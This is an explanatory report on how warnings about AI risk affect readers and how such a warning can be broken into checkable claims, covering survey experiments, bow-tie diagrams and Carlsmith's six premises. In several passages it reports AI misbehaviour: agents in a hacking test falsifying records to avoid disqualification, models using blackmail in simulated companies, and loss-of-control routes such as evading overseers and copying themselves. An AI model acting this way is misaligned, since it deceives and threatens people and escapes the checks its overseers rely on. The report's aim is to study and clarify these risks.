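Slovic's theory needs an extra assumption to predict how threatening a list of hazards will feel, because people in the surveys rated each hazard separately. If readers judge a list by its most dreaded item, the sentence about AI should feel about as threatening as "may soon escape human control" would alone, and the other clauses should hardly matter. If dread spreads from one item to the items near it, discrimination should seem worse in that list than it does elsewhere. The surveys don't show which assumption is right. Because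 they compare different hazards, they also don't show that describing the same hazard in more dreadful terms makes people more afraid of it.

### Fear, and something to do about it

Some warnings are meant to make people act as well as feel threatened. Psychologists call a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to act a "fear appeal". The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) describes a review by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues of experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014, covering 127 articles and more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a fear appeal would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. Albarracín said the team found no circumstances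 in which fear appeals backfire.

Other researchers are far less enthusiastic about fear appeals. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites reviews that found they change behaviour only in rare circumstances, when people feel both vulnerable to the threat and able to do something about it. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since an appeal can change what people think and intend without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. The only study in the review that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

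Both camps agree that it helps to tell people what they can do about a danger. Albarracín's team found larger effects when messages included such advice, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a general consensus in its favor. Researchers distinguish "self-efficacy", the belief that one can carry out an action, from "response efficacy", the belief that the action works. A smoker may be sure that nicotine patches work and still doubt that they can quit, or the reverse.

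The usual explanation is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises. In this model, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they believe they can respond, for example by getting vaccinated. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, reject the message or decide that the threat is exaggerated. Albarracín's conclusion casts doubt on the claim about helpless people, because that claim describes a circumstance in which fear backfires.

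The sentence about AI doesn't tell readers what they can do. Albarracín's averages suggest that it would still shift attitudes a little, though less than a version with advice would. The model predicts that frightened readers may dismiss it. Both predictions go beyond the evidence, because most of the experiments concerned one threat to a person's own health and one action that person could take. An individual can check a chatbot's answer or challenge a rejected job application, but can do very little alone about a system that escapes human control.

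A list makes good advice harder to give, because each danger may need a different response. The 2023 pause letter avoided this problem by proposing one remedy for several dangers, but it was up to AI laboratories and governments to carry it out. Ordinary readers could only sign the letter. Whether signing made them feel less helpless would have depended on whether they thought the laboratories would listen.

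## What have experiments found about wording and perceived threat?

Several research teams have tested AI warnings and descriptions on readers. Their experiments mostly compare different kinds of danger or different wordings, which is similar to comparing ways of grouping risks but not the same. All of them took place before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so readers today may start from different opinions.

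### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis, also called the crowding-out argument, is the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

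Each study had four groups. One saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a few opening lines. A second group saw headlines about immediate risks, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that their tone and political slant would be as similar as possible. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All three ran between February and June 2024.

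The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. P is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if all were false, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect (β) | P | Adjusted P |
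|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
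| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate risks are also positive, whereas distraction from those risks should have lowered the ratings. The only one of the seven that remains statistically significant after the adjustment comes from Study 1, where the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

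The exception is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2 in people's ratings of how much impact immediate harms would have. Its adjusted P value only just misses the threshold, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it, but Study 3 didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect in Study 3, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as in Study 2. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated every statement.

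In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, even though a catastrophe for humanity would do far more damage than a set of biased decisions. One possible reason is that people give anything bad a high mark on a scale that stops at 10. If so, the scale can't measure how much worse they think one outcome would be.

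### What the "capability" question measured

The clearest effects in the table come from a question that Hoes and Gilardi later came to distrust. In Study 1, they asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realised that the answers might mix how likely a problem was with how much impact it would have. The wording also combines what AI could do with what it will do, and someone could believe that AI is able to cause a catastrophe but never will.

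In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions. But the reported coefficients for existential risks all come from the "capability" question, so it is less certain that the headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely.

They also used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for answers that rise and fall together. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, or "factors", so people didn't have one level of worry about AI that they applied to everything. Researchers therefore have good reason to avoid asking a single question about "the threat from AI", since two people could give the same answer with different dangers in mind. The result describes how people's opinions cluster, not whether the dangers themselves share causes.

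### Distraction in institutions

The distraction hypothesis could be true for institutions even if it is false for readers. A reader can rate two dangers as equally serious without giving up anything, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

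People in Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies also ranked risks by impact, but the article concentrates on the separate ratings. Rankings come closer to a choice between priorities and would be a better test of distraction, because moving one risk up the list pushes another down.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* disputes the claim that concern about existential risk distracts politicians from present harms. It cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in September 2024 vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harms, and signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes. It argues that politicians have electoral reasons to address harms voters can see, that companies want to protect their brands, and that attention to one risk doesn't always take attention from another. It also cites suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can increase attention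 to other risks.

Since that paper appeared in January 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report have all dropped or demoted bias and kept loss of control. The distraction hypothesis predicts this pattern for institutions, so the paper's claim that attention to present harms has held steady now looks too strong. But the officials and drafters gave other reasons, such as existing laws and a narrower remit, and nobody has shown that they would have kept bias if there had been fewer warnings about extinction. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar institutions that heard more or fewer of these warnings.

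*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an early reply to the Nature editorial on "AI doomsday", questions whether the two kinds of risk should compete. Its author, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that regulation has to deal with both and that splitting the work would be inefficient. The essay also quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. For example, a government that lets companies deploy opaque systems today may find them harder to remove once hospitals and banks depend on them. This is an argument about what institutions should do, and a badly run institution could still neglect one risk for the other.

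### Does human-like language make AI seem more dangerous?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether phrases such as "the model thinks" change what readers believe, as critics of such phrases often assume. They recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

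Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests products on Amazon or films on Netflix. Each set of articles had two versions with the same content. The version with human-like wording said that nobody understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". One version called recommendation systems "smart engines", and the other called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use.

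The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who should take responsibility for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety tests work. They judged the results mainly with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = p(data | H₁) / p(data | H₀)

H₀ is the hypothesis that the wording makes no difference, and H₁ that it makes some difference. A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data were five times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Its inverse, BF₀₁, measures the evidence for no effect. Hou and colleagues treat values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

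A high P value can mean either that the wording had no effect or that the study had too few people to detect one. A Bayes factor can distinguish between these. For loss of control, with both technologies combined, BF₀₁ was 7.14, so the data were about seven times as probable if human-like wording had no effect as if it had one. Starting from even odds, this gives about an 88% probability of no effect (7.14 / 8.14).

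Twelve of the 13 combined outcomes favoured no effect in this way. The remaining one, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

These figures depend on how large an effect H₁ predicts, which researchers must specify before calculating a Bayes factor. Hou and colleagues set the typical size at one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. Their evidence is therefore against effects of about that size, and they could easily have missed a shift of a twentieth of a point. When they assumed effects half as large, the Bayes factor favoring no effect on loss of control in the recommendation-system group fell from 4.88 to 2.58, which is inconclusive.

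The results for language models alone are also weaker than the combined ones. The evidence favoured no effect for only seven of the 13 outcomes, and loss of control wasn't among them (BF₀₁ = 1.94). This comparison matters most because warnings about scheming or rogue AI are nearly always about language models, but it remains unresolved.

Participants read for part of one session, the whole task took 38 minutes on average, and 89% of them had already used a chatbot. An article's choice of verb may not change the minds of people who have used a product themselves. Years of headlines could have more effect, or could already have had it. The result also doesn't settle the dispute over mental words, since a phrase can be inaccurate without changing readers' opinions.

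### What the alarming articles changed

To test whether an hour's reading could change anyone's mind at all, Hou and colleagues gave another group, 97 people after exclusions, a "Doomsday" packet of three unedited extracts. These came from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models that used blackmail in simulated companies.

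This packet did change opinions. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 36.87 for lower confidence in safety testing. The result on loss of control was inconclusive (BF₁₀ = 0.68), even though much of the packet was about AI escaping control.

Average agreement with statements about loss of control fell in every group after the reading, probably because the later statements were more extreme. The researchers had used different statements before and after to avoid repetition. One of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to agree with. One of the later ones was that people may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off.

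The other groups can serve as an informal control, since chance determined who read what.

| Average change on a five-point scale | Language models, human-like | Language models, neutral | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, neutral | Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that people may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
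| Positive view of AI's impact on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

Agreement about loss of control fell least among people who read the Doomsday packet. They started at about the same level as the other groups and finished higher than any of them, which suggests that the packet made loss of control seem more plausible. Hou and colleagues didn't test this comparison, so it needs a proper analysis. The other two changes look more reliable, because every other group moved in the opposite direction.

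The researchers conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its language. This is a reasonable guess, but the Doomsday packet differed from the others in both. Its extracts are full of human-like and urgent phrases, including "with the clock ticking", and nobody read a calmer version of the same warnings.

The packet also covers false information, lost jobs, autonomous weapons, deception, power-seeking and human extinction, and any of these could have worsened people's view of AI. However, there was moderate evidence that the packet did not change expectations about AI replacing human work, even though Hinton talks about jobs in it.

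People who had read the packet also seemed to use more human-like language when they later described a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.67 for this, which is inconclusive by their own rule, though they call the evidence strong.

### Should writers stress everyday harms?

Some advocates believe they will do better by talking about harms people can recognise from daily life. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends this in its guide *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The guide tells advocates to define AI as a process for finding patterns in data, explain that people are involved at every stage, and give concrete examples of harm to marginalised communities.

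The survey experiments behind the guide involved 7,867 American adults, according to a methods supplement from FrameWorks Institute. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before ChatGPT was released and ending before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Participants read one of 32 short messages, or no message, and then rated statements about bias, government policy and misconceptions about AI.

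Some messages about AI bias changed people's answers by a few per cent. A message that AI "amplifies" society's biases lowered belief that AI is unbiased by 4.0% relative to the control group. An "echo" metaphor raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which could be chance, but a version that also mentioned powerful people raised it by 6.5%.

With 32 messages and several outcomes, some results should pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by luck. Even five tests per message would make 160 tests, and about eight would pass if no message worked. FrameWorks Institute mentions no correction for this and graphs the results for only about seven of the messages. The surveys measured whether people understood bias, not how threatened they felt.

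The guide's claims about existential fear are based on much smaller studies. In interviews and focus groups, participants who had thought that AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. Examples of social injustice then shifted the focus groups' discussion from existential threats to preventing harm. The focus groups included 36 people and the interviews 100, with no comparison group that discussed AI for as long without the messages.

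FrameWorks Institute counts both changes as successes. But a system can escape control without being conscious, so the participants were reassured by a fact that is irrelevant to the danger. And if talk of present harms pushes existential risk out of a conversation, this is the distraction hypothesis in reverse. People who object to one kind of distraction should object to the other, unless they have separate reasons to think the neglected danger is small.

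One of the guide's sample messages also reverses the relationship between spending and risk. It describes a health algorithm in which "lower spending equals higher risk", so Black patients lose out on care. In the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, lower spending produced a lower risk score. The message could therefore persuade readers that bias is harmful while misinforming them about how it happens.

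Opinion surveys offer a different kind of support for stressing everyday harms. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI. Faked photos and audio that could manipulate an election came first, with almost 40% "extremely concerned". Calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second, while robots caring for the elderly worried fewer people.

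In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans described their fears in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Lost jobs came up 144 times, misinformation 55, AI becoming uncontrollable 49, and bias 26. So "everyday harms" is too broad a category for this advice, since people brought up jobs far more often than bias. Some people also raised loss of control without a headline to prompt them.

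Surveys of this kind show what people already worry about, which doesn't reliably predict what a message will change. Somebody who is already extremely concerned about faked election videos can't move higher on the scale, and may have more to learn from an article about hiring software. To find out which message works, researchers need to give different people different messages. Hoes and Gilardi did this, and one of their groups saw only headlines on immediate risks, but their article focuses on the effects of the existential headlines.

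### An hour of argument at Harvard

Headlines and short messages are weaker treatments than a full argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a Harvard audience that heard a full argument in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience also asked questions.

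Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both before and after, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The answer format partly explains why this change looks so large. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so a few people moving up one range was enough to move the median up a range too. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

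People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, but two people are far too few to show this.

There was no control group, so the effect of the argument can't be separated from that of the setting. People had just heard a speaker make a case, in a room with others who had chosen to come, and may have felt some pressure to agree even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and the unconvinced may have been more likely to leave or to skip the second. The two authors were also the speaker and the moderator. They acknowledge most of these problems in their paper.

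Still, the event probably changed some answers, since few people would revise such an estimate within an hour for no reason. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that their beliefs really changed. But a one-sided or mistaken argument can also make people more confident, so the added confidence doesn't show that the new estimates were more accurate.

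The Harvard audience was far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that left out the assumption about unimpeded companies. Before the event, 93% of attendees agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll.

The question also grouped extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who left the lecture more worried about losing control, but no more worried about dying, would have given the same answer as someone who now expected extinction.

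### The same claims, together or apart

None of these studies tests the effect of grouping claims. Such a test would need two sets of people to read the same claims in the same words, one set reading them together and the other separately. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group headlines of only one kind, so nobody read a mixture. Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the wording, and their Doomsday packet had no ungrouped version.

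Two other studies are relevant but don't answer the question. One of the messages from FrameWorks Institute described the uses of AI in everyday life, a second added a passage on bias, and a third also added generative AI. Comparing them would show the effect of adding claims, but the added claims also add information. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI ranked much higher when experts chose from the full list of risks than when they rated each risk separately, but the respondents and the question they were asked also differed.

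No published experiment on AI risk appears to have made the comparison directly. It wouldn't be hard to run. Here is a simple version with the three claims about deception, discrimination and escape from human control:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Alone | Only the claim about escape |
| Together | All three claims in one paragraph |
| Apart | The same three claims, word for word, as separate items with unrelated news between them |

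Both groups receive the same information, so the difference between "together" and "apart" would be the effect of grouping. The difference between "alone" and "together" would show how adding the other two claims changes people's response to the most frightening one. Psychological theories of adding and averaging predict different results for this comparison. Half of the people in the last two groups should read the claims in reverse order, since a list that ends with escape may feel different from one that begins with it.

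The experiment should ask people to rate the likelihood and severity of each danger separately, for the reason Hoes and Gilardi found. It should also ask them to divide a fixed budget among the dangers, which would test for distraction more directly than ratings can. Another question could ask whether reducing discrimination would make AI less likely to escape human control. If people in the "together" group said yes more often, the paragraph would have led them to infer a causal link that nobody had claimed.

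Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. For a difference of 0.1, they would need about 1,570 in each group, or about 4,700 across all three groups. Study 3 had slightly more participants than that.

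## How can a statement about AI risk be split into claims that can be checked?

An experiment on readers can show what grouping does to their opinions, but not whether the grouped claims are true. To find that out, someone has to take the statement apart and check each piece. The procedure below does this for the specimen sentence:

> AI systems deceive their makers, discriminate against users and may soon escape human control.

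1. Split the sentence until each claim has one actor and one outcome.
2. For each claim, write down who or what acts, by what mechanism, under what conditions and with what outcome. Add the type of evidence, the likelihood and the severity. Where the sentence gives no answer, write "not stated".
3. Decide what joins the claims. One may cause another, they may have a common cause, they may be alternative routes to the same outcome, or they may simply be items in a list.
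4. Combine probabilities only in the way the join allows.
5. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can name an observation that would count against it.

### Splitting the sentence

The example statement divides easily into three claims, but each must be more precise before it can be checked. The phrase "AI systems" doesn't specify how many. If it means "at least one", a single lying chatbot is enough to prove the first claim, and even a thousand honest ones can't refute it. If it means "all" or "most", nobody has the evidence to check the claim. The phrase also has to cover both agents that write and run code and an algorithm that only gives patients a score. The simplest fix is to name the system.

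Much of the evidence on discrimination concerns people affected by systems they don't use, so "users" is the wrong word for them. The patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over never used it, and job applicants don't use the software that rejects them. A checker who looked only for harm to users would miss both cases.

The third claim needs a probability and a date in place of "may" and "soon". It also covers several events, because escape requires ability, tendency, opportunity and persistence.

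*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard for risk scenarios. A scenario should name the initial hazard, the conditions that have to hold, the events in causal order, the safeguards that might stop them and the final harm. The paper criticizes published estimates of AI risk for mostly measuring what models can do. A model's score on a hacking test is one input to an estimate of risk, but it doesn't measure who would use the model, what they would target or what damage would result.

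### Who acts, on purpose or not, and when

Three of the entries come from the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository. "Entity" is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, "intent" is whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

| | Deception | Discrimination | Escape |
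|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Other: people chose the target, and the algorithm produced the scores | AI |
| Intent | Intentional, if false records helped the agents pass a test | Unintentional | Not stated |
| Timing | Not stated: developers test models both before and after release | After deployment | Not stated |

The entry for discrimination matters most in practice. Someone decided that the algorithm should predict cost, so a coder who wrote "AI" as the entity would leave out the people who could fix the problem. Slattery and colleagues coded the entity as "other" for 21% of their risks, and accept that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together.

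The repository attributes 42% of its coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and places 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These are shares of the risks that people have listed, not measures of how often anything goes wrong. The repository doesn't record likelihood, severity or the links between risks, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

### Whether it has happened

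The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards separates damage from the possibility of damage. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
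- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, so near misses count as hazards. The categories above an ordinary incident are the "serious" incident, such as a death, and the "disaster", which may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

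By these definitions, the hospital algorithm caused an incident, because sick people did not get extra care. The July break-in at Hugging Face was probably also an incident, since harm to property includes financial and reputational damage to organisations. A falsified record that misled nobody would be at most a hazard. Loss of control in the strict sense is a hazard for now and could be a disaster if it happened.

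The scheme attaches no probability to "plausibly", so a sceptic and a worried researcher can apply the same definition to the escape claim and disagree. Perset and Aranda also count "AI-related risks" as hazards, which blurs the distinction safety engineers try to keep between hazards and risks. But they allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one, so the scheme can cover a biased hiring tool.

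### Drawing the mechanism

A bow-tie diagram shows how a harm comes about and what might stop it. The unwanted event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers are placed between the causes and the event, and mitigating barriers between the event and its consequences. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) adds "escalation factors", which are conditions that weaken or defeat a barrier.

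Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for loss of control:

| Part of the diagram | Their example |
|---|---|
| Causes | New capabilities emerge; an AI rapidly improves itself; an AI only appears to share its developers' goals |
| Preventive barriers | Adversarial testing; limits on computing power; tools for interpreting models |
| Central event | People lose effective control over a powerful AI agent |
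| Mitigating barriers | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; a prepared incident response |
| Consequences | The AI pursues its own goals; it acquires resources; global catastrophe |

The sketch is only an illustration, but its weak points show how a diagram can make problems easier to spot than a paragraph does. An AI that pursues its own goals could just as easily be a cause of the central event as a consequence. Human oversight is also an odd barrier to put after people have lost control.

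In this diagram, deception is mainly an escalation factor, because it can defeat adversarial testing that might otherwise have stopped the system. Deception alone doesn't put a system out of anyone's control. Discrimination has no obvious place in this bow-tie and needs its own. The central event would be an algorithm ranking Black patients below equally ill white patients. The cause would be the use of cost as a stand-in for illness, and one preventive barrier would be to predict illness directly.

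For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents to draw bow-tie diagrams for risks they had tried to reduce. The researchers also asked how each cause was linked to the developer's own agent. The same question is worth asking about any general warning, because a cause that nobody can link to a particular system is still a guess.

Bow-ties are quick to draw, but *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns that they tend to oversimplify and often record what people already know without producing new knowledge. They also contain no probabilities by themselves. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) describes the bow-tie as a qualitative model to which analysts can add numbers.

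### Saying how likely it is

People disagree about what "may", "plausible" and "unlikely" mean, so some organisations tie such words to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66%, "unlikely" as at most 33%, "very unlikely" as at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1%. Its scale does not include "may". The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately, because a probability can rest on strong evidence or on very little.

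Likelihood terms can still mislead when they are given without severity. Forecasters in one tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. On the IPCC's scale that is "very unlikely", which is correct but sounds like a reason to stop worrying. Few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. Severity therefore needs to be rated separately. Britain's National Risk Register does this by plotting likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance appear in different parts of the chart.

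With these tools, the record for the specimen looks like this. "Deployment" means evidence from ordinary use, "laboratory" means evidence from a test, and "argument" means reasoning about what would happen. (A fourth type, "model", covers calculations and simulations, and none of these claims depends mainly on it.)

| | Deception | Discrimination | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | Agents in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test | A scoring algorithm and the health systems that used it | Not stated; presumably future AI agents |
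| Mechanism | Falsifying records, apparently to avoid disqualification | Predicting cost as a stand-in for illness | Not stated; perhaps evading oversight and copying themselves |
| Conditions | An automated scorer that agents wrongly expected to punish them | Lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill white patients | Ability, tendency and opportunity |
| Outcome | Misleading records | Sick patients missed extra care | People can't regain control, or only at extreme cost |
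| Evidence | Laboratory, though the agents attacked a real company | Deployment | Argument, with laboratory evidence for some steps |
| Likelihood | It has happened | It has happened | Not stated; estimates vary widely |
| Severity | Low in itself, higher if it hides something worse | Serious for the patients | Possibly worldwide and permanent |

The specimen sentence claims so little that almost nothing in the table comes from it. Someone who already knew the evidence had to supply the rest, and another person might have supplied different cases.

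### What joins the claims

Only a comma and "and" connect the three claims, so a checker has to use other evidence to work out how they are related. Deception could contribute to escape. Deception and discrimination can have a common cause in language models, but the hospital algorithm wasn't a language model. Nothing connects discrimination to escape except that they appear in the same list. The escape claim could come true in more than one way, since people could lose control to a system that deceives them or by handing over too many decisions to systems that don't.

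The joins matter because they determine the arithmetic. Suppose that escape requires four steps, with these invented probabilities:

- A system becomes able to evade its overseers: 0.8.
- If it is able to, it tries: 0.5.
- If it tries, it gets access to the computers it needs: 0.4.
- If it gets access, it survives attempts to stop it: 0.25.

The steps form a chain, so the probabilities multiply:

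0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04

Three of the four steps have a probability of at least 40%, yet the whole chain has a probability of only 4%. Adding a fifth step makes the story more vivid but the outcome less probable. A safeguard that halves the probability of any one step also halves the probability of the whole chain.

A list works differently. Suppose that three independent hazards have probabilities of 0.3 for a biased decision system, 0.1 for a harmful deception and 0.02 for an escape. The probability of at least one is 1 minus the probability of none:

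1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.38

Most of this total comes from the mildest hazard, and without the escape it would still be 0.37. A headline that announced a "38% chance of AI disaster" over a picture of a killer robot would present the probability of a milder event as if it were the probability of the one pictured.

The escape is still important, even though it is the least likely of the three hazards. If the hazards would do 1, 10 and 1,000 units of damage, their expected damage is 0.3, 1 and 20 units, and the escape accounts for about 94% of the total. A single figure for "AI risk" can therefore support very different headlines, because the mildest hazard contributes most to the probability while the escape contributes most to the expected damage.

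A common cause also changes how probabilities combine. If two faults each have a probability of 0.2 and are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.36 and the chance of both is 0.04. If one flawed training method always causes both and nothing else causes either, both chances are 0.2. Dependence can also develop over time. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attackers, who learn from their first hundred failures. An analyst who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

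### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to split a whole argument into checkable claims is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to estimate probabilities for the same premises.

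| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
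| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | About 5% | About 0.2% |

Unlike the specimen, Carlsmith's argument has a date, a chain of causes and at least one threshold that anyone could check, a trillion dollars in damage (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina). Carlsmith accepts that other parts, such as the phrase "much harder", are too imprecise for a prediction market. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims that researchers can test one at a time, such as the claim that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use.

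The table is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and far lower probabilities to the last three. The widest gap, a factor of eight, is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would escalate until everyone was disempowered. Two people who compared only their totals might have argued about whether advanced AI is coming, even though the less worried side was more confident that it is.

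Carlsmith regards the last premise, unlike the others, as substantially a question of ethics, because the answer depends partly on how good a future run by AI systems would be. No experiment can settle that, so a critic should set the premise aside before comparing forecasts. Without it, the products are about 5.4% and 0.5%.

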